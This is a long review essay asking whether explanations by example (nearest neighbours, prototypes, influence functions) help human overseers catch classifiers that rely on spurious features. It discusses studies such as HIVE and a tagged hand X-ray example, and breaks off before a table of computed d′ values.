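# Do explanations by example help human overseers catch models relying on the wrong reasons?

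## What explanations by example are, and what catching a wrong reason means

An explanation by example justifies a machine-learning model's output by showing other cases. These may be close neighbours of the input, cases the model treats as typical of a class, or the training examples that most influenced the output. The main alternative, feature attribution, scores parts of the input, such as pixels or words, by their importance to the output. Both are meant for an overseer, a person who must decide whether to accept a single output or the model as a whole.

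Doctors use hand X-rays to estimate how mature a child's bones are, and image classifiers can learn to do the same. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained such classifiers on data with a planted flaw. They pasted a hospital's tag onto the X-rays of children below puberty, and the networks learned to use the tag as a sign of "pre-puberty". A reviewer at that hospital might see a tagged X-ray, the network's correct output ("pre-puberty") and three similar X-rays from the training data with the same label. The three X-rays would look like decent support for the output, but the network would very probably have given the same output for a sixteen-year-old's hand with that tag in the corner.

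The tag is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection to the task. Adebayo and colleagues point out that deciding what counts as proper takes knowledge of the field, because a tag can predict the label in the training data as well as any bone does. Such flaws also arise without anyone planting them. The same paper cites a network for hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. To test directly whether a network relied on the tag, the researchers added it to X-rays that lacked it and that the network had put in some other class, then counted how often the output changed to "pre-puberty". They called the network spurious if this happened more than 85 per cent of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10 per cent of the time. Only someone who already has the tag in mind can run this test. Explanations by example are meant to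 show people cases that bring the tag to mind.

### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour explanation shows the training cases closest to the input. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) describes the general method, which is to use a function to score how relevant each training case is to the input, then show the case with the highest score. The main choice is the scoring function, which has two ingredients.

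Measuring how similar two cases are requires a representation and a measure of closeness. The representation is the list of numbers that stands for each case. It can be the raw input (for an image, its pixel values), the activations of the network's last hidden layer, just before the output, or the activations of all the hidden layers joined into one list. The measure of closeness compares two such lists as vectors. Common choices are the straight-line distance, the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and the dot product, which also grows with their magnitudes.

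A distance between raw inputs contains no information about the model. Hanawa and colleagues checked this with a randomization test on image, text and tabular classifiers. They ranked the training cases by relevance under a trained model, then again under a model with random parameters. With raw inputs the two rankings were identical, so a good model, a flawed one and one that had learned nothing would all get the same "explanation". Straight-line distance and cosine similarity in the last hidden layer passed the test. The test concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually used.

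A toy example shows how much hangs on it. Describe each X-ray by two numbers: a score for bone shape, between 0 and 1, and a tag value, which is 1 if the tag is there and 0 if it is not. The query is (0.2, 1). Training case A is (0.2, 0), with exactly the same bones and no tag. Training case B is (0.9, 1), with quite different bones and the tag. Let both carry the label "pre-puberty", as could happen if the hospital tagged most but not all of its young patients, so that neither label gives anything away. Suppose also that the model gives the tag three times the weight of bone shape. In the model's own terms the distances from the query are then:

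to A: √((0.2 − 0.2)² + (3 × (1 − 0))²) = 3

to B: √((0.2 − 0.9)² + (3 × (1 − 1))²) = 0.7

| Space used for the search | Distance to A | Distance to B | Case on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own, with the tag weighted three times | 3 | 0.7 | B |
| A space that ignores the tag | 0 | 0.7 | A |

A reviewer who gets B sees that the bones do not match, so something else must have made this case "similar", and the tag is the obvious candidate. A reviewer who gets A sees a perfect match of bones and has no reason to worry. The model and its flaw are the same in both rows; only the search differs. The search can hide the flaw even if it gives the tag some weight. With these two cases, it returns A whenever the tag's weight is below 0.7. A search on raw pixels would probably behave much like the bottom row, since a tag covers a small corner of the picture.

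Some methods are designed to stay in the top row. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) pairs a neural network with a nearest-neighbour search over the same data and passes the network's weighting to the search. Each activation's contribution is the activation multiplied by the weight that connects it to the predicted class. The search uses these contributions to favour cases that the network puts in the same class and for which similar features mattered. In the paper's example, a network forecasts 23 tons of grass for a farm next week, and the explanation is a week from two years earlier with similar weather and fertilizer that yielded 22.5 tons.

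Even when the search for examples is faithful, the overseer must still work out which resemblance mattered, because real cases resemble one another in many ways at once. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) examined an image classifier's known mistake of labelling a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". Earlier researchers had interpreted this as a bias about skin colour. Papernot and McDaniel used the last hidden layer to retrieve the ten nearest training images for that class, and found seven black and three white basketball players. The balls in these pictures were also in the air and close in colour to the football, and many of the players wore white and held their arms as Obama did. When they cropped the football out, the output changed to "racket", and the neighbours were now all white tennis players, dressed in white on green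 lawns, with a hand raised. The original neighbours shared several features that could have explained the label, and the cropping narrowed them down. Papernot and McDaniel judged the ball to be an important factor but did not rule out skin colour.

### Prototypes

A prototype is a training case, or part of one, that a model or method treats as typical of a class. The best-known design is ProtoPNet, an image classifier that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. ProtoPNet classifies an image by comparing it with prototypes, whereas a nearest-neighbour search is usually added afterwards to explain a model that does not itself use neighbours. ProtoPNet's classification has three stages.

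The backbone, an ordinary convolutional network, turns the image into a coarse grid. For the bird photographs in the paper, the grid has 7 by 7 cells, and each cell holds 128 to 512 numbers that describe one patch of the image.

The prototype layer holds a set of learned lists of the same length, ten for each of 200 bird species. It compares each prototype p with the description z of every patch and keeps only the best match:

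similarity(p) = max over patches z of log( (‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε) )

Here ‖z − p‖² is the squared distance between patch and prototype, and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. The similarity is large when some patch is very close to the prototype and falls towards zero when none is. Because the similarity is the maximum over all patches, the overseer can also use the position of the best patch to see where in the picture the match occurred.

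The last stage computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the similarities, and each class has its own weight for each prototype. In the paper's example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow has a similarity of 3.954 to a prototype for that bird's head and 1.447 to one for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. Training starts with a weight of 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. With those starting weights, the two prototypes would add about 3.23 to the score of the clay-coloured sparrow (3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447) and about −0.53 to that of the Brewer's sparrow.

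To make the prototypes fit to show to people, the procedure replaces each learned prototype during training with the nearest patch description from a training image of the same class. The "that" in "this looks like that" then refers to part of a real photograph.

For the hand X-rays this could work very well. A ProtoPNet with the tag flaw might hold a prototype that is just a patch containing the tag, and the reviewer would see one corner matched with another. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, count among the design's main attractions that users can examine the prototypes and check whether the model has learned something undesirable. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers on models of this family, report that early versions tended to learn prototypes of the background. They also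 describe why a prototype can be hard to read. The displayed rectangular patch often includes several things, such as the edge of the tag and the tip of a finger, and a match does not show whether shape, colour or texture produced it. The network's measure of similarity may also differ from what people find similar.

### Training-data attribution

Both families described so far rely on resemblance. Training-data attribution is instead based on the learning process, and estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output. The direct method is to delete one example, retrain the model and compare the results, which takes a million retrainings for a million examples. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, note that researchers accept variants of this retraining as the gold standard when they have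 the training algorithm.

An influence function approximates the result from a single trained model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took the idea from robust statistics and made it practical for neural networks. The formula is:

I(x_t, x_i) = −∇ℓ(x_t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x_i)

- x_t is the test case and x_i one training example, each together with a label. For an explanation, the label of x_t is usually the model's own output.
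- ℓ is the loss, a number that is large when the model's output fits the label badly.
- ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss. It has one entry for each parameter of the model, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises.
- H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how steeply that loss curves in each direction. H⁻¹ is its inverse.
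- ᵀ (transpose) lays the first gradient on its side, so that the whole product comes out as a single number.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Giving the training example x_i slightly more weight pushes the parameters against the gradient of its loss, which lowers that loss. The other training examples limit this shift, more where the average loss curves steeply than where it is flat, and H⁻¹ accounts for this. So −H⁻¹∇ℓ(x_i) is the shift in the parameters per unit of added weight, and multiplying it by ∇ℓ(x_t) gives the resulting change in the loss on the test case. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains the sign. A negative value means that extra weight on the example lowers the test loss, so the example is helpful, and a positive value means that it is harmful. Deleting one of n examples changes its weight by −1/n, so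 the predicted change in test loss is −I/n.

In the tagged X-ray example, giving more weight to a tagged pre-puberty image strengthens the link between tag and label, which lowers the loss on the query. Such images would likely get large negative values even when their bones look nothing like the query's. An untagged image with identical bones might get a value near zero if the network hardly uses bones.

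Influence can also differ from resemblance in ways that are less helpful to an overseer. Koh and Liang compared the two on a simple classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Training examples that the model fitted badly had more influence, so outliers can fill the top of an influence ranking. Some 7s in the training data made a 7 in the test data seem less like a 7 to the model, because the model treated them as very different from the test image. Ranking by pixel similarity misses these harmful examples entirely. An overseer who expects the most influential examples to look like the test case may therefore find them baffling, and may be wrong to count that against the model.

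The derivation assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss. Deep networks do not satisfy this assumption, so practitioners replace H with an approximation that they can safely invert, and researchers dispute how good the resulting estimates are. Wei and colleagues observe that an overseer who has only the finished model cannot go back and measure what an example contributed during training. The overseer can still measure the model's sensitivity to the example, which is how the model changes if it is trained a little further with the example and without it.

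### Wrong answers and wrong reasons

A wrong answer is an incorrect output. A wrong reason is reliance on an improper feature, and it can yield correct outputs as well as incorrect ones. The two come apart clearly if one sorts a model's outputs by both. The counts below are invented, for 100 X-rays from the hospital with the tags:

| | Output rests on the bones | Output rests on the tag |
|---|---|---|
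| Output correct | 60: nothing wrong | 35: right answer, wrong reason |
| Output incorrect | 4: ordinary mistake | 1: wrong answer, wrong reason |

A reviewer who catches all five incorrect outputs may have done so by reading the bones and ignoring the explanations. This reviewer has objected to only one of the 36 outputs that rest on the tag, and did so because "this hand is too old", not because the network goes by the tag. A colleague who worked out the role of the tag on the first morning would still accept the 35 outputs in the top right cell, because they are correct. Both would therefore get the same score on a test of error detection, even though only the colleague has caught the wrong reason.

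The top right cell matters because its contents depend on the setting. If the network moves to a hospital that puts the same tag on every patient, including adults, many outputs based on the tag will become errors, and no one could have predicted this from the old error rate.

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) formalises part of this. It uses f for the true mapping from inputs to labels, g for the model's mapping, and z for model error, which is 1 where f and g disagree and 0 elsewhere. z does not depend on how g arrives at its output. In a task with only two labels, a person who sees the model's prediction and knows whether it is wrong also knows the true label, so testing whether people can detect errors amounts to testing whether they know f. Using a causal model, the paper argues that explanations derived from g can by themselves improve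 a person's understanding of g, but can improve their understanding of f or z only in combination with intuitions the person brings to the task. For the X-rays, such an intuition might be that hands at six look different from hands at sixteen. To recognise the wrong reason, the person needs to know instead that a tag has no bearing on age.

### What the human studies measure

Experiments with people differ in which of these abilities they test, and readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another, so four outcomes need to be kept separate.

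The most common test is whether people can spot a wrong answer. Participants see a prediction, with or without an explanation, and either make a final decision or say whether they agree. In the 32 human studies that Chen, Feng and colleagues sorted, the most widely used measure was the accuracy of the person and the model together.

Some studies instead have participants predict the model's output. In one of the surveyed experiments, people read profiles of criminal defendants and guessed what the model would predict about each. A good score shows some grasp of g, but it can be easy to get. If a model is right 95 times in 100, a participant who knows the subject and gives the correct answers will also match the model 95 times in 100, with no idea that it uses a tag. A more precise test changes the input and asks what the output would be now. Asking what the network would output for the same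 hand without the tag tests for the flaw, but the experimenter has to think of the tag first, and the question reveals the tag to the participant.

Asking participants to name the wrong reason is a more direct test. Experimenters have had participants pick the most and least influential features from a list, or point out features that a developer should remove. How much a correct answer shows depends on the prompt. "Hospital tag" looks out of place in a list of bones, and a participant might choose it for that reason alone. It is harder to write "it seems to be using the label in the corner" without being given a list.

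Rejecting a flawed model is the outcome closest to real oversight. Adebayo and colleagues measured it by asking participants to rate how likely they were to recommend a model for deployment, on a five-point scale from "Definitely Not" to "Definitely", and to give a rationale. A low rating for a flawed model is weak evidence by itself that the participant caught the flaw, since they may distrust every model or may just have seen too many mistakes. It needs to be compared with ratings for a sound model, which the study included, and the rationale helps to show whether the flaw was the reason for the rating. Someone may also notice the tag but approve the model anyway because its answers have been fine so far.

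### Reliance

Much of the experimental work takes its terms from research on advice. Overreliance is accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance is accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes reliance, which is behaviour that an experimenter can observe case by case, from trust, which is an attitude that participants usually report themselves. A person may distrust a system and still have to use it. The review found 22 studies since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance objectively, 20 of them with novices, but no settled agreement on how to measure it.

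The crudest way of measuring reliance is to count how often people agree with the model. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, this lumps together people who followed the model and people who would have given the same answer anyway. Most of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review therefore record a decision before the participant sees the model's advice and another afterwards. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) classifies the possible combinations. Overreliance is when the person starts out right, the model is wrong and the person switches. Underreliance is when the person starts out wrong, the model is right and the person keeps their answer. The same records also give a rate of correct self-reliance, which is how often people keep their answer when they start out right and the model is wrong.

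All of these measures depend on whether the output was correct, not on what produced it. If the reviewer with the 100 X-rays accepts the 35 correct outputs that rest on the tag, each counts as appropriate reliance. The reviewer could score perfectly and still recommend that the next hospital use a network that relies on the tag. A study that finds less overreliance therefore shows only that participants accepted wrong answers less often. Evidence about wrong reasons has to come from studies in which the researchers knew of a flaw in the model and checked whether participants found it.

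## The view that similar cases help people judge a model

The argument for explanations by example is that they suit the way people already make decisions. A radiologist with a difficult image may think of earlier patients, and someone guessing a stranger's salary may think of people who do the same job. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) heard people making guesses of this kind recall similar cases from their own experience. Similar cases from the training data give people more of the evidence they already use. Feature attribution requires a less familiar judgment, such as whether age should count for twice as much as education. Most people have no settled view on such questions, and a few participants in the study rejected a correct prediction because they disliked the weight given to a feature.

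Holders of this view also argue that examples interfere with reading less than coloured highlights do. Highlights sit on top of the text, and one participant described reading highlighted text as "scan the pink, scan the blue". Neighbours sit beside the case, so an overseer can read the case first and look at them later or not at all. An overseer can also easily notice, without knowing how the model works, when the nearest training cases with the predicted label look nothing like the input.

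*Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype network built for intensive care. The network sorts recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEGs) into seizures, four other potentially harmful patterns and "other", and each of its prototypes is a real recording. Eight clinical workers, including a nurse and an EEG technician but no EEG specialist, classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart. In one round they worked alone. In the other they saw a comparable prototype and a bar chart of the model's class probabilities. Average accuracy was 47 per cent without the model and 71 per cent with it, and all eight people improved.

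Nobody in that study saw the bar chart without the prototype. A clinician who ignored the prototype and chose the tallest bar would also have improved, as long as the model was right on more than 47 per cent of these recordings, which it very probably was. In a separate experiment, reported in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people whether plates of food exceeded a given fat content. People were right 46 per cent of the time working alone, 68 per cent with recommendations from a simulated AI, and 74 per cent with both recommendations and explanations. The recommendations alone account for 22 of the 28 points gained. If clinicians respond in a similar way, most of the gain on the EEGs came from the bar chart.

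### Two neighbours beside each prediction

Chen and colleagues looked more closely at how people use examples. They chose 26 participants from 237 volunteers. Most had graduate degrees, and 42 per cent described themselves as experts in machine learning. Half of the participants read a profile from US census data and judged whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read an online biography and picked one of five professions. For each task the researchers had trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees.

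Each participant judged 16 cases without the model's help, then the same 16 in a different order with the model's prediction shown, thinking aloud throughout. Eight of the predictions came with a feature attribution, either a bar chart or highlighted words. The other eight came with the two nearest neighbours from the training data, each shown with the model's prediction and the true label. The model was right on five of every eight cases, or 62.5 per cent. Its accuracy on fresh data would have been about 81 per cent for incomes and 75 per cent for biographies, but the researchers wanted enough errors to see how people dealt with them.

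| People's accuracy | Alone | With feature attributions | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, all cases | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Biographies, all cases | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |
| Both tasks, model right | 70% | 88% | 88% |
| Both tasks, model wrong | 44% | 21% | 44% |

The last two rows pool the paper's counts for the separate tasks. With examples, people did better than the model and better than they had done alone, a result that many experiments of this kind have failed to achieve.

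The sample is small, with thirteen people per task and a standard error of about three to five points on each average. For the gain from examples over working alone, the p-value was 0.07 on incomes and 0.04 on biographies. Chen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and ask readers to be cautious about the p-values and look at the trends instead. The study also had no condition in which people saw predictions without explanations, so the gain could come from the examples or from simply having a prediction. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of explanation, because people saw predictions with both.

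When the model was right, people did equally well with examples and with feature attributions, answering correctly in 114 of 130 decisions with each. The results differed only when the model was wrong. On those cases, feature attributions cut people's accuracy by about half, while with examples they did as well as they had alone, but no better. This is good evidence that examples leave people's own judgment intact, but much weaker evidence that examples improve it.

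The recordings of people thinking aloud suggest how this came about. Chen and colleagues found three routes by which participants overrode the model.

One reason participants overrode the model was a strong opinion about the answer itself. A participant who knew something about haulage ignored the prediction for a truck driver, reasoning that drivers who carry private goods earn well. Participants could still rely on such opinions when they were shown examples. With feature attributions, they were more likely to admit that their own opinion was weak and go along with the model. When predicting incomes, participants with feature attributions abandoned a correct answer for the model's wrong one eight times, and in five of those cases they had said they were unsure.

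People also reasoned about features. They compared the case with its neighbours and asked whether the differences mattered, for instance whether an associate's degree is much worse than a bachelor's at a given age. If the case closely resembled a neighbour whose true label differed from the prediction, they took that as evidence against the model. One participant rejected the prediction "teacher" because the biography mentioned the same sort of "sophisticated" art venues as the two neighbouring biographies, both of which described professors.

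The remaining way was to notice a sign that the model was unreliable on this kind of case. A few people shown feature attributions did so when some features counted for the prediction and others against it, while most people shown examples did so when the model had been wrong about the similar examples.

Thinking aloud may have made all of this more common than it would be in ordinary work. Buçinca and colleagues ran their food task both online and with 11 people who talked as they worked. Online, 63 per cent preferred an AI that listed ingredients to one that showed similar plates, but 8 of the 11 who talked preferred the similar plates. The researchers suspect that having to talk made people attend to explanations they would otherwise have skimmed, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in their study. An overseer who works through a queue of cases without thinking aloud may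 not compare similar cases so carefully.

### When a poor match works as a warning

The food experiment gives the clearest support for this claim. The AI's recommendations came with either a list of the ingredients it had recognised or four similar plates that fell on the same side of the fat threshold as its recommendation. In one case it mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who compared the picture with the similar plates could see the mistake. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 63 per cent of the time with similar plates and 48 per cent with ingredients. When it was right, they did so 78 per cent of the time with similar plates and 81 per cent with ingredients, too close to tell apart. People trusted the AI slightly less when it showed similar plates.

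The researchers wrote the AI's outputs and chose what it showed instead of using a real model, so its mistakes were visible by design. They also do not break down the results without explanations by whether the recommendation was right or wrong, so the 15-point gap could mean that similar plates helped, that ingredient lists hurt, or both.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, used a real image classifier and included the missing comparison. They showed 320 members of the public a photograph with the classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some people saw only this. Others also saw either a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that mattered most to the output, or the three training images from the predicted class that were closest to the photograph in the network's last convolutional layer. About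 half of the participants judged photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 mostly everyday categories, and the rest judged photographs of dogs labelled by breed. The table gives accuracy on unaltered photographs, with GradCAM as the heatmap method.

| Shown with label and confidence | ImageNet, label right | ImageNet, label wrong | Dogs, label right | Dogs, label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
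| Nothing more | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Heatmap | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Three neighbours | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

On everyday objects, the neighbours helped a little in both columns. The paper's explanation, which supporters of examples would expect, is that people could see a mismatch. When the network labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", for example, the lorikeets shown beside it had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. On dogs, the neighbours made people almost nine points worse at rejecting wrong labels. If the network mistakes one breed for another that looks nearly the same, the nearest examples of the wrong breed will look right to anyone who is not a dog expert. Neighbours therefore help overseers catch a wrong label only when the overseers know enough to see the mismatch.

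The study also tested photographs with small alterations designed to fool the network. Across all ImageNet images, people shown neighbours were more accurate than people shown the GradCAM heatmap, at 76.1 against 72.6 per cent, a statistically significant difference. On dogs, people shown neighbours were significantly less accurate than people given no explanation, at 57.2 against 61.7 per cent. In a small follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers on ImageNet, accuracy was 76.7 per cent with neighbours and 68.0 per cent with GradCAM.

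Before every question, participants in all groups saw a short definition of the predicted class and three typical training images from it. Even the people with "nothing more" had therefore seen some examples, so the experiment measured what the nearest examples add to typical ones. Showing examples to people who have none could well have a larger effect.

The result also depends heavily on the mix of right and wrong labels, which the test split equally for unaltered photographs. When Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results to match the ordinary mix of dog photographs, neighbours scored highest, at 82.9 per cent, ahead of the network with a confidence cut-off at 81.1 per cent. The network is right with high confidence on about 71 per cent of those photographs, so people who accept more labels score better. A hospital or bank that measured only overall accuracy could adopt neighbours on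 these figures and miss that its staff had become worse at rejecting errors.

Showing which parts match may make the comparison easier for people without expertise. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) tested this with 709 people, on ImageNet and on photographs of 200 bird species. One of their classifiers takes a vote among the 20 nearest training images and shows up to five from the winning class. Another starts with the 50 nearest, reorders them by how well their five best-matching patches agree with the input, and draws boxes around those patches. A third is an ordinary network without explanations. Each group of participants judged equal numbers of right and wrong predictions.

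On birds, people who saw patches marked with boxes rejected 53.5 per cent of wrong predictions, compared with 41.2 per cent for people with no explanation and 33.2 per cent for people who saw plain neighbours. People who saw the boxes also accepted fewer correct predictions than people with no explanation, 86.0 per cent against 89.9 per cent. These comparisons are rather loose because the groups judged different classifiers on different photographs. Another group allowed a closer comparison, because they saw the same kind of neighbours as the first group but with the boxes hidden. Their overall accuracy was 65.7 per cent, compared with 69.7 per cent when the boxes were visible. On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference, and people with no explanation were the most accurate, at 81.6 per cent.

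The researchers offer two guesses about why the boxes helped on birds. One is that the reordered neighbours were more varied, which gave people more evidence against a wrong label. The other is that some boxes fell on background or uninformative patches, which may have made people doubt the prediction. The second guess is relevant here because a match on the background is a wrong reason, and these people may have noticed it. But rejecting a correct label for that reason would have counted as a mistake.

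### How much the neighbours' labels give away

In the study of incomes and biographies, the neighbours came with something that the image studies left out, namely whether the model had been right about them. The published counts make it possible to see how much this mattered. They cover 78 decisions in which the model was wrong and the participant had examples:

| Model's predictions for the two neighbours | Participant's final answer correct |
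|---|---|
| Both wrong | 20 of 23 |
| One wrong | 5 of 22 |
| Both right | 9 of 33 |

People were much more likely to catch the model's mistake when it had mispredicted both neighbours, but one mispredicted neighbour helped no more than none. The pattern was even stronger among people who had made the same kind of mistake as the model when working alone, and so had no correct first answer to fall back on. They reached the right answer in 7 of 8 cases when both neighbours were mispredicted, and in 3 of 32 otherwise. There were also no false alarms, since the model had not mispredicted both neighbours in any of the 130 decisions where it was right.

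These labels give the overseer a rough estimate of the local error rate, which is how often the model fails on cases like this one. With two neighbours the estimate can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent, but that was evidently enough to be useful. The overseer can use it to decide whether to rely on the model without knowing why the model fails.

Chen and colleagues argue that participants must have done more than read off labels, because copying the neighbours' true labels would have given only 63 per cent accuracy on incomes and 60 per cent on biographies. But someone could do much better on incomes without reading the profile, by accepting every prediction unless the model got both neighbours wrong, and giving the opposite answer when it did. This strategy would have been correct in 78 of 104 decisions, or 75 per cent, compared with the participants' 71.1 per cent. The rule was chosen after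 seeing the data, so this figure is somewhat too high, and it does not prove that participants followed the rule. It does show that the labels were sufficient for the whole improvement on that task.

The way the researchers chose the neighbours supports the same conclusion. They measured distance using the raw profile and the words of the biography, so the choice of neighbours contained no information about the model. Participants could learn about the model only from its predictions for the case and the two neighbours.

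The people who gained most were those least able to reason about the task. The five participants who scored lowest when working alone averaged 43.8 per cent, then reached 70.0 per cent with examples and 52.5 per cent with feature attributions. People picked for a low first score tend to do better the second time, but that applies to both kinds of explanation. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the warning from mispredicted neighbours, the only one of the three routes that needs little knowledge of the subject. They also suspect that an earlier experiment found no advantage for examples partly because it showed only training cases that the model had predicted correctly.

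Labels cannot explain every benefit of examples. In the food experiment, the similar plates always agreed with the AI's recommendation, and in the 2021 image study, all three neighbours came from the predicted class, so the labels could not signal an error in either study. People still caught more errors with similar plates than with ingredient lists, and on ImageNet they caught slightly more with neighbours than without. When the subject is familiar, a visible mismatch between the example and the case seems to help people catch errors even if the labels agree.

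When a model relies on a spurious feature, though, the neighbours' labels would probably mislead a reviewer. In the hand X-ray example, the neighbours of an X-ray with the hospital's tag would mostly be other tagged X-rays of young children, which the network would have classified correctly. A reviewer looking for mispredicted neighbours would find none and feel reassured, even if the X-ray in question belonged to a sixteen-year-old. Mispredicted neighbours appear where a model does badly on its training data, and a spurious feature lets it do well there. Neighbours from another hospital, where the tag is unrelated to age, could expose the errors, but someone would first have to think of looking there.

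### Whether people learned the model's reasons

A defender of examples can reply that some participants clearly learned more than an error rate. In four of the biography decisions where people kept a correct answer when the model disagreed, they mentioned features they had picked up from the neighbours, such as the art venues. In two further cases, people who had started out wrong also learned something new from the examples. It would be hard to learn these things from a bar chart.

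But the participant who noticed the art venues learned about the task, in this case about professors' biographies. The participant did not learn whether the random forest used the names of venues, and did not need to know this to answer correctly. The same knowledge would have helped just as much with a model that had made its mistake for a completely different reason.

Buçinca and colleagues tested understanding of the model more directly in a separate experiment with 183 people. Participants learned the true fat content of each plate and predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64 per cent of the time whether the explanation showed similar plates or listed ingredients. When the explanation itself contained a mistake, accuracy fell to 40 per cent with similar plates and 41 per cent with ingredient lists. The kind of explanation that helped people catch wrong recommendations therefore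 gave no advantage in predicting the AI's behaviour. The two experiments used different people and different tasks, and the AI was again a simulation, but the result fits the idea that catching errors and understanding the model are separate abilities.

A mismatch can sometimes reveal the reason for an error as well as the error. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues (2022), a classifier that votes among neighbours labelled a photograph of an ibex "parachute". The neighbours were parachutes in a blue, cloudy sky, and the ibex also stood against such a sky. Anyone who sees the pictures together can guess that the classifier relied on the sky. The wrong label helps a great deal, because it prompts the viewer to ask what an ibex and a parachute have in common. If the photograph had shown a parachute, the label would have been correct and the same neighbours would have looked like ordinary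 support for it, even though the classifier might still have been relying on the sky.

The remarks about gender in the study by Chen and colleagues come closest to catching a wrong reason. Some participants, mainly those with experience of machine learning, discounted a prediction because the model had given different predictions for neighbours of different genders. Comparing cases led them to object to what the model might be using. But they already believed that models can be biased in this way, and two profiles that differ in gender will usually also differ in age, hours or occupation. Chen and colleagues did not count these objections or test whether the random forest relied on gender, so we don't know whether the participants were right. Several participants asked for a way to check such things, and one wanted to change some of the person's details and see whether the prediction changed.

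## The view that similar cases mainly raise trust

Overseers can spot a mistake when the neighbours look unlike the input. Sceptics doubt that this happens often, because a search for neighbours returns the best match available. Many methods search only the training cases with the predicted label, and a large training set will nearly always contain some that look similar to the input. Suppose the predicted label is wrong, and only one in a thousand training images with that label would look convincing beside the input. If there are 5,000 images with that label, and they vary independently, the chance that at least one looks convincing is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99 per cent.

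The similar cases probably match the input more closely than average when the model is wrong, because models tend to confuse an input with a class it resembles. In an example from *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020), a network read a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the explanation showed training images of 0s that looked like 6s. An overseer who sees these images learns that the output fits the training data and may wrongly conclude that the output is correct.

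The argument also assumes that people look for confirmation. Someone who sees an output together with cases chosen to support it will tend to notice resemblances, which are easy to find between, for example, any two photographs of small brown birds. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, use the term confirmation bias for people's tendency to believe a prediction when given an explanation for it.

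Most of the experiments test wrong outputs, where overseers could notice a mismatch between the input and the similar cases. There is no such mismatch when the output is correct but relies on a spurious feature, as with the tagged X-ray of a young child.

If the sceptics are right, examples should make people accept more outputs, including wrong ones, without making them better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. To test this, a study must measure people's willingness to accept outputs separately from their ability to tell which are right, and include a comparison group that sees the same outputs without examples. HIVE's results can be used to separate willingness from ability, but HIVE had no such comparison group.

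### What people accepted in HIVE

Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies with 50 people each, 950 in all, recruited on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each study tested one of four kinds of explanation on one task. Two kinds were heatmaps, and the other two used prototypes from the models ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. At each branch, the model checks whether part of the photograph matches a prototype, and the sequence of yes and no answers leads to a class.

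Both prototype models classified photographs of 200 bird species. The researchers hid the species names so that people would have to use the explanation instead of what they knew about birds. They also greatly simplified the displays. For ProtoPNet, they kept the matches between prototypes and parts of the photograph but dropped most of the technical detail.

In the agreement task, a participant saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. With ProtoPNet, people accepted 73.2 per cent of correct predictions and 53.6 per cent of incorrect ones. With ProtoTree, the figures were 66.0 and 62.8 per cent.

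Signal detection theory offers a way to read such pairs of numbers. It assumes that each prediction strikes a person as more or less convincing, that this impression varies from case to case along a bell curve, and that the person accepts whatever passes some threshold. If people can tell right from wrong at all, the curve for correct predictions sits higher than the curve for incorrect ones. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is called d′:

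d′ = z(share of correct predictions accepted) − z(share of incorrect predictions accepted)

Here z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A second number, c, describes the threshold and is minus the average of the same two z values. A negative c means the person leans towards accepting.

Kim and colleagues did not report d′ or c. The values below come from applying the formulas to their published group averages:

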